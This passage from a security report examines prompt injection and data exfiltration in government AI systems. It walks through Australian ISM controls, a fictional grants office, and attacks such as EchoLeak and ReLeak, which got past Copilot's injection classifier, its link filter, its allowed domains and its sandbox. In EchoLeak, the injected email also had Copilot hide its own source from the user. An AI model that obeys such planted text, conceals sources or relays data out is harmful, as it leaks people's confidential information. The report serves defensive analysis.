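Until December 2025, the Manual had two controls that clearly applied to prompt injection. Under ISM-1923, developers were to mitigate the OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications, a list of common weaknesses whose first entry is prompt injection, including the indirect kind. Under ISM-1924, they were to evaluate user prompts for adversarial input.

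The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew ISM-1923 and added a much larger set of AI controls. This was an improvement in most respects, but it left ISM-1924 as the only control under the Manual's heading for prompt injection. In the grants office, the hostile text is in the document rather than in the user's prompt, which is an official's harmless request for a summary.

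| Release | Main changes on AI | Bearing on injection |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Withdrawal of the OWASP control; new controls on permissions, rate limits, model integrity and output filtering | Narrow permissions limit damage; rate limits slow repeated attempts |
| March 2026 | Boards accountable for AI; no training on an organisation's data without consent | None directly |
| June 2026 | No direct access to public sources from AI that processes classified data; human approval of risky actions; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Closes off web pages as a direct route; approval can stop an injected action |
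| September 2026 | Minimal tools and permissions for agents; retrieved content stays untrusted; logging of tool use; stronger approval rule | Aimed squarely at indirect injection |

The June control on public sources, ISM-2112, is mainly meant to stop classified text from leaking into web searches, but it also keeps out hostile web pages. GovAI Chat can currently draw on a list of trusted websites. If its managers follow the control, they will have to change that feature before the service takes PROTECTED data.

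Under the June version of ISM-2113, organisations had to configure AI applications to flag risky actions for human approval, but each organisation decided which actions were risky. An organisation that counted very few actions as risky could comply while requiring approval for only those few. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) replaced this with a requirement for human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

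The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) gives examples of actions a person should approve: changing privileges, disabling security controls, committing money, moving data outside the system boundary, and anything else that can't be undone. The application should show that person the proposed action, its target, the data it would disclose and the likely consequences. Organisations should consider requiring two approvals for exceptionally serious actions.

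Requiring an official's approval before data leaves the system would considerably help the second version of the grants office. The official would see the recipient and contents of each email to the charity before it was sent. Most officials would stop a request for missing accounts that had another charity's accounts attached. The software should build the approval screen from the actual email, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring description of it. If the office sends fifty such emails a day, officials may start approving them out of habit.

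ISM-2113 helps much less with the first version, because moving a file from one queue to another isn't obviously high-impact, and putting $240,000 in a summary isn't an action.

### The September controls on untrusted content

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) state that a model may treat instructions in a document, email or web page as legitimate, and that checking, cleaning and marking the text "cannot be relied upon" to eliminate indirect prompt injection. ISM-2158 therefore requires developers to treat retrieved content as untrusted throughout, even after cleaning it, and to prevent it from overriding system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or human approval requirements.

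Most of the list in ISM-2158 is achievable. Ordinary code can enforce access controls, tool permissions and approvals outside the model, where text in a document cannot change them. System instructions are harder to protect because they sit in the same sequence of tokens as the document, and no developer can guarantee that the model will keep following them. An assessor who marks that part of the control as fully implemented has probably accepted a filter or a test result as proof. A false income figure does not override anything on the list, so an attack that relies on one can succeed even in a system that complies with the whole control.

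ISM-2157 is more precise. It limits a tool that an agent calls to whatever both the user and the task are allowed to do:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

A senior grants officer may be entitled to open 3,000 applicants' files, but a check on one charity needs only that charity's file, so the search should open only that one. With that limit, an attacker who injects text can't exploit the officer's wider access. The September release also added a register of AI agents, with a separate identity for each, so that a department can see which agents exist and what they can access.

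These controls apply to "agentic" applications, which call tools or other systems on their own. The first version of the grants office has no tools. Its PDFs aren't user prompts, so ISM-1924 doesn't clearly cover them. A sensible assessor would apply the advice on untrusted content anyway, and the Manual's general controls on input still apply. But no AI-specific control clearly covers systems like the one in the municipal study, where a stranger's document changes a summary that an official relies on.

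The logging control, ISM-2159, has a similar gap. It covers tool calls, external requests and outputs in enough detail for an investigation, but not the text that the model received. The June release also added a control under which applications securely delete prompts and outputs when someone removes a chat. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* points out that deleting a visible chat may leave copies in logs, indexes and backups. Those copies are a privacy problem, but after an attack they might be the only evidence. An agency needs to decide before an incident how long to keep the model's inputs.

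ISM-2126 is one of the most useful September additions, although it isn't an AI control. Written with synthetic impersonation in mind, it has staff confirm a requester's identity through a separate trusted channel before they change bank details. Fraudulent payment or contact details were the most harmful kind of attack in the municipal study. A phone call to the number already on file would stop a payment to the wrong account, whatever details the model had produced.

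### What an older assessment covers

An IRAP assessment measures a system against the Manual, which changes through the year, according to *What Is the ISM?* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Cybernion. The report on a service assessed in November 2025 would cover areas such as encryption, staff and access, and it might cover the two older AI controls if the service had an AI application in scope. It couldn't cover human approval, untrusted content or agents' permissions, because the Manual didn't yet have controls for them.

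A provider may also have added its model service after the assessment, in which case the report doesn't cover the model. Cybernion notes that IRAP assessors will now test a system against the AI controls added in June 2026 if it runs an AI feature and holds data classified OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. An agency should ask for the date of the assessment, the edition of the Manual and a list of the services in scope.

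Even a current assessment mainly shows that controls exist. It can confirm that an application screens documents without showing how many attacks get through. The Australian Signals Directorate now recommends penetration tests every six months instead of every year, and an agency could include hostile applications in those tests at little extra cost. The Essential Eight, a short list of security measures that Australian organisations often use to rate themselves, doesn't address this because none of the new AI controls count towards it.

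### Who does what under GovAI Hosting

Under an arrangement called shared responsibility, a cloud provider secures the buildings, machines and basic services, and the customer secures whatever it builds on them.

Under GovAI Hosting's terms, the platform supplies isolated environments, encryption at rest and in transit, logs of administrative actions, multi-factor login and a network that restricts internet access. The agency designs, develops and operates the application. It also completes its own security assessment before using real data, meets its privacy obligations and adds the guardrails its use requires.

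The agency controls nearly everything that affects prompt injection. Its programmers choose how to extract text from the PDF, where to put it in the context, what the model may search and what the official sees. An agency could receive a perfectly secure platform and still build a grants system in which the model gives every application the same authority as a user's request. This division of responsibility is reasonable, because the Department of Finance can't know how much harm a wrong verdict would do at each agency, but it means that small agencies with few AI specialists take on the hardest part.

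Two of the entry conditions help by limiting the service to low-risk uses and requiring a senior executive to sign the agreement. An assistant that checks eligibility for $250,000 grants might not count as low-risk. Its owners would then have to find another platform, where the division of work would probably be the same. Since March 2026, the Manual has also included a principle that organisations document shared responsibilities and tell every party about them. The grants office's document should name the person who tests the application against prompt injection.

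### Older models in government regions

Government and onshore cloud regions don't always have the model versions that commercial customers use. In June 2026, GovAI Hosting listed GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as its onshore OpenAI model on Azure, alongside GPT-3.5 and open-source models. The US personnel agency's public chatbot runs on GPT-5.6. The delay depends on the supplier and how customers access the model. GovAI's customers can also get Anthropic's models through Amazon.

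American government regions have delays too. Anthropic first made its Mythos cyber security model available in GovCloud on 30 November 2026, about seven months after organisations in an earlier programme began using Mythos models to find software flaws. No grants office would use Mythos to check applications, so this shows only that a model can take a long time to reach a separate region.

An older model has probably had less training against injection. In the Enron email experiment, planted messages hijacked GPT-4o, and attackers have had two years to find and share wording that works on it. But the Gray Swan competition results suggest that a newer version isn't automatically safer. Differences between suppliers, and between tasks, can easily outweigh a year of progress.

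The delay also makes published results less useful. Developers test the models they are about to launch, so an agency using a two-year-old version may find results only for newer versions, or results that predate the strongest attacks. The agency will have to run its own tests.

The advantage of a fixed version is that test results stay valid as long as the model and the software around it stay the same. Before switching to a new version, the grants team should run the same set of hostile applications on both, because a model that resists more attacks on average can still be worse at protecting the field that decides where a file goes.

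## How information can still leave an isolated system

A false figure in a summary can do harm without leaving the department. Stealing information is harder, because the model has to pick up something secret and the secret then has to get from an isolated environment to the attacker. In the known cases, the information left mostly through the victim's own software, over approved connections.

### Three conditions for theft

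Willison (2025) explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data by prompt injection when a system has access to private data, processes text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advised people who combine tools to avoid having all three conditions at once. He distrusts guardrail products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he called a failing grade in web security.

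The first version of the grants office system processes strangers' text, but it has little private data to steal and no tool for sending anything out. The record search gives the model access to other organisations' files, and the email function lets it send them. Someone could now use a paragraph on page 31 to instruct the model to look up a rival charity's audited accounts and include them in a routine request for missing documents. Either addition would have been much safer without the other, so a department that approves features one at a time could easily miss the problem.

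The conditions can also be spread over several systems. Suppose the grants software saves its summaries in the department's records, and a separate correspondence assistant searches those records and sends emails. The correspondence team may believe its assistant works only with trusted internal text. But if a saved summary contains a hostile sentence from a charity, the assistant meets all three conditions. To find this, a review has to follow the text from one system to the next.

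### Exits

**Links and images.** When somebody opens a web address, anything after the site's name goes to the site's server, which usually logs it. If a hijacked model writes a link to the attacker's site with a charity's bank details at the end of the address, the attacker receives those details when somebody clicks. An address of 2,000 characters, which most servers accept, has room for about 300 words.

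The official's browser loads images automatically, so displaying an answer that contains an image is enough to send the request, without a click. Even an application without tools can therefore leak information if the page that shows the summary also loads external images. The grants team could prevent this by showing the model's output as plain text.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. An email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. The information left only if the user clicked the link. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

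By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products that had leaked data through prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The suppliers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data had left. This was sensible, but it left the models as easy to hijack as before, so attackers could still extract data through any other route they found.

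**Email and messaging.** Restricting the email tool to the address on the applicant's file prevents the model from writing to an unknown third party, but in the grants example the attacker is the applicant. The office therefore has to control the content of the email as well. If the tool could send only one of four standard letters, with no free text, the model's choice of letter would convey at most two bits of information, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions.

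An attacker can use web search to send data out of an isolated system, even though the tool seems only to bring information in. Search queries leave the system, and opening a page sends its full address to whoever runs the site. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email contained hidden instructions for the model to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that included the data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers who discovered ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

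ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or employer. A department that uses a hosted model may also have no record of such requests if the model's tools run on the provider's side, and its firewall can't block traffic that never crosses its network. The Australian control that keeps AI systems with classified data away from public sources addresses this route, provided the supplier has actually switched off access to those sources.

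A connector links the model to another service, such as a shared drive. Willison described a single connector that met all three conditions, for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read public problem reports, which anyone can write, as well as private code, and it could submit proposed changes in a way that exposed the private code.

A folder shared with a state government looks internal to the official who uses it, but people outside the department can read it. If the model can write to that folder, it can send them information without an email tool.

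**Permitted domains.** Many organisations allow outgoing traffic only to approved domains, but the firewall usually checks only the first server that a request reaches. Some approved services fetch other pages on request, for example to preview a link, and an attacker can use such a service to relay data to a server that is not approved. The firewall records only the connection to the approved service.

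Attackers can also use trusted domains to get in. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search that together could expose emails, meeting details and private files after a user clicked one link. The Next Web noted that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the usual phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

**Letters.** Even in the first version of the grants office, information has one slow way out, because the official writes to applicants. Suppose a hostile paragraph gets the model to include the office's internal scoring rules in its explanation of why an application failed. An official in a hurry may paste that explanation into the refusal letter. Information can also leak this way through a reply to a member of parliament or a document released under freedom of information law.

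Network controls wouldn't detect this, because an authorised person is sending an ordinary letter. The attacker gets very little information and has to wait months for it, but a single number, such as a competitor's price in a tender, can be worth the wait. Text copied from the screen might also contain invisible characters, like those in the 2024 Copilot case. Software can remove these before the official copies anything. Recognising that a paragraph contains something the applicant shouldn't know is much harder, and only the official can do it.

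### EchoLeak

The best-documented data theft route of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Only an organisation's own staff could use Copilot, and Microsoft had added several safeguards to stop an outsider's email from causing data to leak, but the researchers bypassed them one after another.

Microsoft relied first on a classifier to recognise hostile instructions and keep them from the model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack email written as though its instructions were for the employee who received it. The email never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. An office can't block every email that asks its reader to do something.

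The second assumption was that Copilot would rarely retrieve a stranger's email when an employee asked about internal matters. Because retrieval works passage by passage, the researchers sent one long email with many sections. Each section was headed as a guide to a different staff topic, such as leave or induction, and contained the attack. An employee's question about any of those topics could bring up the matching section. The researchers could do this without knowing which embedding model Copilot used.

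Once the email was in the context, nothing separated it from the organisation's own data. Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal sites, and the attack could reach anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. The email contained an instruction to select the most sensitive item in the context, so the attacker didn't have to know what secrets the organisation had. Ravia called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text directs the model to data the outsider has no right to see.

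To get the data out, the researchers used a gap in Copilot's filter, which removed links to external sites from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would have had to click a link, so the researchers switched to an image, which the browser would load by itself. The filter missed the image's address because of the same gap.

The browser then blocked the image because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list of approved domains Microsoft had given it. The team searched the list for a service that would forward a request. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, required no invitation and fetched any address it was given. The browser sent its request to Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's.

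The last safeguard was the employee, who might have become suspicious if an answer about annual leave had cited a stranger's email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its references.

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question about one of the topics the email covered.

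*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The changes included removing unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. These options are the more interesting change because they address how the attack got in, but using them makes Copilot less useful for handling email, which is partly why people bought it.

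Microsoft and Aim Security published the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, and Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. Customers would have had trouble checking whether they had been affected, because the final request could come from a Microsoft server.

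Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, though other accounts often present it as the start of real attacks by prompt injection. It was new in how little the victim had to do. Ravia also wrote that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to an administrator would have prevented it. Aim Security had a reason to stress this because it sold a competing safeguard, but the point is serious for a government customer. For about four months, every organisation with Copilot relied on a supplier to repair a flaw that the organisation didn't know about.

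Reddy and Gujral compared defences that might have stopped the attack. They expected that strict limits on where the browser can send requests would block the automatic leak, but that marking external text for the model would not be enough. They ran no experiments, so this is an informed opinion. It does fit the history of the case, because Microsoft's list of allowed domains stopped the attack until the researchers found a domain on it that could relay the data.

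### ReLeak, eighteen months later

The same Aim Security team, by then part of Cato Networks, returned to Copilot in 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three new zero-click attacks that steal data through Copilot. The team used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts. Each attack again began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection classifier, but each sent the data out by a different route.

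In one route, similar to EchoLeak, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetched the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

In another case, Copilot created a document with the data inside a link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explained that Copilot saved the file to the organisation's storage, where Microsoft's background software later followed the link, even if the employee had closed the chat. The team made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. An agency that monitored only Copilot's answers would have missed the leak.

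The third exit is the most worrying for anyone who relies on isolation. Copilot can write and run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block, and a program running inside sent confidential data directly to an external server.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gave the dates of the repairs.

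| Exit | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Generated documents | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Image fetched by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

The team had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the repairs took about four weeks to three and a half months. Cato knew of no affected customers. Only the sandbox flaw, rated 8.6 for severity, had a full public record when the report came out, so outsiders couldn't yet check the other two against Microsoft's account. The researchers didn't show all three flaws working together in one attack.

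Cato concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells AI security products, and Microsoft did close every route for data to leave that it was told about. But Copilot's history supports the criticism, because its new abilities to create files and run programs each gave a hijacked model another way to send data out. A department that adds a feature to its own system should expect the same, and should test from inside the system whether a request can get out instead of relying on the supplier's description.

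### Leaks between colleagues

Information can also reach the wrong person without an attacker and without leaving the protected cloud. Suppose a grants officer asks the model whether there is anything to know about a charity before its funding is renewed. The record search runs under the software's own account, which can open every file in the department. It finds a draft from the fraud team, which has been investigating the charity for three months. The officer now knows about the investigation and might accidentally reveal it to the charity.

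A search under the officer's own account would have prevented this if the fraud team's folder was properly locked, but many folders aren't. Microsoft says Copilot opens only what the user has permission to view, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* pointed out that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups often give staff more access than intended. Michael Bargury, whose Google Drive attack is described earlier, said his company had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who shouldn't have had it.

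According to Bargury, organisations designed their permission systems for people, who give up when a search becomes tedious. A folder with overly broad permissions, six levels down in a shared drive, was fairly safe when somebody had to browse to it. Under the same permissions, a model can search the whole drive in seconds and summarise what it finds for someone who never knew the folder existed, so being hard to find no longer protects the folder.

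Under the need-to-know rule, a person gets sensitive information only if their current work requires it, whatever their clearance. Even if everyone in the department is cleared for PROTECTED files, the grants officer does not need the fraud team's files. Each search therefore needs to be limited by both the user's permissions and the task's, the two limits in the Manual's September control on tools.

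The software has to apply these limits before adding any text to the context. Instructing the model not to reveal the fraud team's draft would be far weaker, because the draft would already be in the context and could affect the answer. Labels alone can also fail. Microsoft has acknowledged and since fixed a flaw that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential in users' sent and draft folders, despite policies meant to prevent this.

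Stored copies need the same access controls as the originals. Retrieval software usually keeps its own index of the documents, so if the fraud team restricts access to its folder, the index may still return the old text to other users the next day. Summaries can also expose restricted information. If the model summarises a restricted file and an official saves the result in an open folder, later searches can return it to anyone with access to that folder.

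Even when the permissions on each file are correct, combining files can reveal something more sensitive than any one of them. An officer may be authorised to open any grant to a women's refuge, and the address in it may be only mildly sensitive. A list of every funded refuge in the country, with addresses, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Compiling it manually would take days and might attract attention, while a model with broad search access could do it in one answer.

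Bargury compared keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, and recommended that organisations concentrate on detecting exposure and reacting quickly. His company sells such monitoring. He is right that no department will ever get all its permissions in order, but once an officer has learned about an investigation, detection can't undo that. It is better to restrict what the agent can search first, starting with personnel, legal and investigation files, and use monitoring for what the restrictions miss.

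### What an air gap would change

An air gap would have stopped the EchoLeak theft. The list of approved image sources that Ravia published includes an address under ic.gov, a domain of the US intelligence agencies, so Microsoft may use similar software in its classified clouds. If somebody imported the hostile email into such a cloud, the model might well follow its instructions, but the request for the image could not leave the cloud.

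The table shows what an air gap would do to each exit in the grants office.

| Exit | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|
| Links and images on outside sites | Closed |
| Web search | Closed |
| Email to applicants | Closed, unless the office adds a mail gateway |
| Connectors and relays | Closed to the internet, possibly open to other internal networks |
| Letters and exported files | Open |
| Answers to the wrong colleague | Open |

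A grants office using an isolated system still has to tell applicants what it decided. One-way devices can bring applications in, but the decisions need a separate path out. Staff might carry them on a disk or pass them through a checkpoint that looks for classification markings, but neither method would necessarily catch a rival's budget figure in the middle of an innocent paragraph. An air gap slows theft and adds a human step, which prevents the bulk copying of thousands of files, but a single valuable fact can still get out.

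Air-gapped systems can also leak information to each other through services they share. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an example that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT. ChatGPT isn't air-gapped, but it keeps each account's programs in a separate container without direct internet access. The containers couldn't contact each other, but all of them could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. That service let any container attach notes to a package and read notes left by other containers.

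Check Point used the notes as a shared clipboard. After a prompt or a shared conversation hijacked the victim's ChatGPT, it took instructions from the notes, read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results there for the attacker's session to collect. OpenAI has blocked this method. An air-gapped cloud that several agencies use would need common services for updates, logs and models. If one of these services had a similar flaw, a hijacked model at one agency could pass files to another agency without any internet connection.

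An air gap would make the system much less useful to this office. The model couldn't email applicants to ask for missing accounts or check a charity's status on the public register, though staff could import a copy of the register each night. Security fixes would also arrive later than on a connected system such as Copilot, which Microsoft repaired for all its customers from its own servers. Staff who found the system too slow might take their work to an ordinary chatbot, which would be a worse leak than most of those an air gap prevents.

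An intelligence agency analysing its own secret reports can accept these losses, because its material is extremely valuable and few of its answers need to go to the public. The grants office receives nearly all its documents from strangers and has to reply to all of them. It would gain more from separating the model that processes an application from the tools that search records and send email, and it can do this while staying connected to the outside.

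## What data-residency commitments cover

The department that runs the fictional grants office has told applicants that their data will stay in Australia. Whether that is true depends on what its suppliers count as data. Processing one application creates copies in several places, and a residency commitment may cover only some of them.

### What one application leaves behind

The office's software sends text extracted from the charity's PDF to a model server for inference, and the server holds that text in readable form while it computes the answer. Most people who hear that their data will stay in the country probably think of the stored PDF rather than the text on the server.

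The server may then cache the long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token in its context. If the next request begins with the same text, such as the office's system prompt, the server can reuse those numbers. They aren't readable text, but they are computed from it.

The office's application and gateway also write logs. The provider may keep separate copies of prompts and answers, called abuse-monitoring records, which it searches for signs of misuse. Its support staff may look at a customer's data to fix a fault, sometimes from another country. Backups can preserve any of this after somebody deletes the original.

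OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface through which a customer's software calls its models, offer Australia as a region. OpenAI stores customer content there when a feature needs to store it, but it doesn't promise to run inference there. Only the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates get both. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have the same storage-only arrangement as Australia. (These terms are for customers who buy directly from OpenAI. The Australian copy of GPT-4o described earlier runs on Microsoft's cloud.)

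OpenAI's commitment also excludes "system data", such as account details, usage statistics and support requests. System data includes the schema for structured output, which is the list of field names and permitted values that the grants office sends with each request. A field name like "queue" reveals nothing sensitive, but if a programmer has written the office's internal scoring rules into the field descriptions, those rules may leave the region even when the applications don't.

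Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for calling models from many developers. AWS's *Data retention*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition, describes a range of settings for Bedrock. Under the strictest, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage, while under the loosest it keeps them and its staff may review them. An agency has to choose a setting separately in each region, and any region without one uses each model's default.

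Agencies can also access Anthropic's models through Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes data residency (where prompts and answers are stored) from inference residency (where the model processes them).

The table compares the three services. "Not mentioned" means that the point does not appear in the pages named here or in Anthropic's retention policy, discussed below. The companies' general cloud contracts may cover it.

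| Data | OpenAI's API, Australian region | Amazon Bedrock | Claude on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | Australia | The region that ran the inference | The chosen region, with a regional endpoint |
| Text during inference | May leave Australia | May leave if the agency turns on cross-region inference | Stays with a regional endpoint, may leave with a global one |
| Cached context | Up to 24 hours, possibly abroad | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
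| Usage logs and metadata | Outside the commitment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abuse-monitoring records | 30 days by default, but customers must get approval for tighter limits before using this region | Depends on the model, up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models |
| Support access | Support requests outside the commitment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
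| Backups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Data-residency commitments can leave a gap on backups. A provider that deletes a record after 30 days may still have it on a backup for longer, so an agency should get the location and lifetime of backups written into its contract.

Support requests are also easy to overlook. An official who pastes part of an application into one to show what went wrong may have sent that text outside the residency commitment. AWS promises that its reviewers work within "the AWS boundary", but that phrase refers to the company's systems rather than a country, and the guide doesn't give the reviewers' location.

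### How inference moves while storage stays

Suppose the grants software sends the charity's text to an address in Sydney. The service there checks the software's key and looks for a free machine running the requested model. If there isn't one, it can forward the text over an encrypted connection to another region, say Stockholm. The model produces the summary there, and the service returns it to Sydney and stores it. The PDF never moved, so it is true that the data are "stored in Australia", even though the text was readable for a few seconds in the memory of a machine in Sweden.

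Providers route requests this way because the machines are expensive and demand is uneven. New models are also available in only a few regions at first. When AWS announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the model on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. One code sample in the announcement used a model name beginning with "global", the prefix that allows worldwide routing, so a developer who copied it would have made a decision about data residency without noticing.

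Keeping inference local can also cost more. Anthropic's global endpoints send each request wherever there is capacity, while its regional endpoints may carry a higher price. OpenAI charges 10 percent more for residency endpoints on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. A team with a tight budget and no written rule requiring local inference will be tempted to use the global option.

Routing can also change where data is stored. If an agency turns on cross-region inference for a model that requires retention, AWS stores the text in the region that processed the request. A department using Fable 5 this way could have 30 days of applications stored in another country, even though every request began in Sydney.

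An agency can prevent that with an organisation-wide policy that blocks every setting except zero retention. Bedrock would then refuse requests to models that require retention. The grants office wouldn't lose much, because it doesn't need Anthropic's most capable model to compare an amount with $250,000.

### GovAI's onshore rule and its exception

GovAI Chat avoids the routing problem because the rule described earlier requires its models to be hosted in Australia and to process data only there. Agencies' own software uses a gateway called the model brokerage service. GovAI advertises this service as having models onshore, with "global inference available", which suggests that agencies can also have requests processed abroad.

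The exception is defensible because new model versions may reach Australian data centres late, and an agency summarising published reports has little reason to wait. But two applications that use the same government gateway can now have different residency arrangements, and an official reading a summary can't tell which application produced it.

The grants office should not use the offshore option. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3*, a checklist for buying small AI trials, data must stay within Australian jurisdictions, and agencies should require suppliers to process and store them on certified hosting or an Australian sovereign cloud. Because the checklist covers processing as well as storage, OpenAI's Australian region would not satisfy it. (Whether a foreign company's data centre in Sydney is fully within Australian jurisdiction is a matter for the next section.)

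### Sweden's restriction

On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which include the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. Both remain available through a platform called Intric, according to bzh.life's *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців*, but TVN24's *Popularne modele AI na liście niebezpiecznych narzędzi. Urzędnicy dostali zakaz* reports that only a small group of authorised staff may use them that way. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns* was therefore too broad in describing the block as a ban on using them for government work.

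The decision followed a review at the Swedish Transport Administration, which found "problematic" uses of AI platforms in official work. Officials worried that staff were entering sensitive information without an agreement on how the supplier would protect it, and that the supplier might store it and train AI on it. Mikael Wettercrantz, the Government Offices' digitalisation director, said such use could affect the country's information security. TechRadar added that the information might be processed in an American data centre. The Swedish tax agency and the National Board of Institutional Care had already introduced similar limits.

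The location of the data seems to have been a secondary concern. The Government Offices recommended Microsoft's Copilot instead, which also comes from an American company but had passed a security review and was covered by a data agreement. That recommendation is a sensible response to staff pasting official documents into personal accounts, but it does not address hostile text in a document that staff are allowed to process.

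When the block took effect, Microsoft had fixed only one of the three ReLeak flaws through which a malicious email could make Copilot send out confidential data. The Government Offices had tightened Copilot's settings but hadn't disclosed how, so outsiders can't tell whether the new settings would have stopped those attacks.

### Why providers want to keep prompts

Many government and business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. This limits what a thief or a curious employee can find. But the provider can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each request on its own may look harmless or like an isolated mistake.

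Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required text processed by its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families, to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed Fable 5.2. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. Customers with zero retention can keep it for other Claude models.

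The policy caused particular trouble on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) noted that inference data for every earlier model there had stayed inside AWS, where the model's developer never saw it. Companies had relied on that in their legal and security reviews. To use Fable 5 in June, they had to agree to send prompts and answers to Anthropic, with human review. AWS has since moved the required review to its own staff and does not share the text with Anthropic. An agency that assessed the service in June would therefore have a report describing terms that no longer apply, even though the model and the cloud are the same.

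Anthropic's argument for looking across requests is sound, but it doesn't establish how long the company needs to keep the data. In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic had never claimed detection requires 30 days specifically.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, announced a compromise in which the 30 days of prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated software searches the text for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's login credentials, so no Anthropic employee has to read it.

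Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but Anthropic can't open the text that triggered it.

The customer receives an alert as a file called a Safety Case, which contains harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security staff look up those transcripts in their own storage, review them and report back to Anthropic. This keeps sensitive text with people who have permission to read it, but a small agency would need someone to review it.

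The system entered public beta on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that eligible customers could use it through Anthropic's own platform, either directly or on AWS, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stay in its environment. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. Anthropic had offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models until the new system was ready for them.

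Storing the full text would help the grants office for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic's. GovAI's gateway doesn't record prompts by default, but with these safeguards the office would have a record of what the model received for 30 days. If applicants hear back after four months, any complaint about a decision would arrive after that record had gone, so the office would need to keep its own copy for longer.

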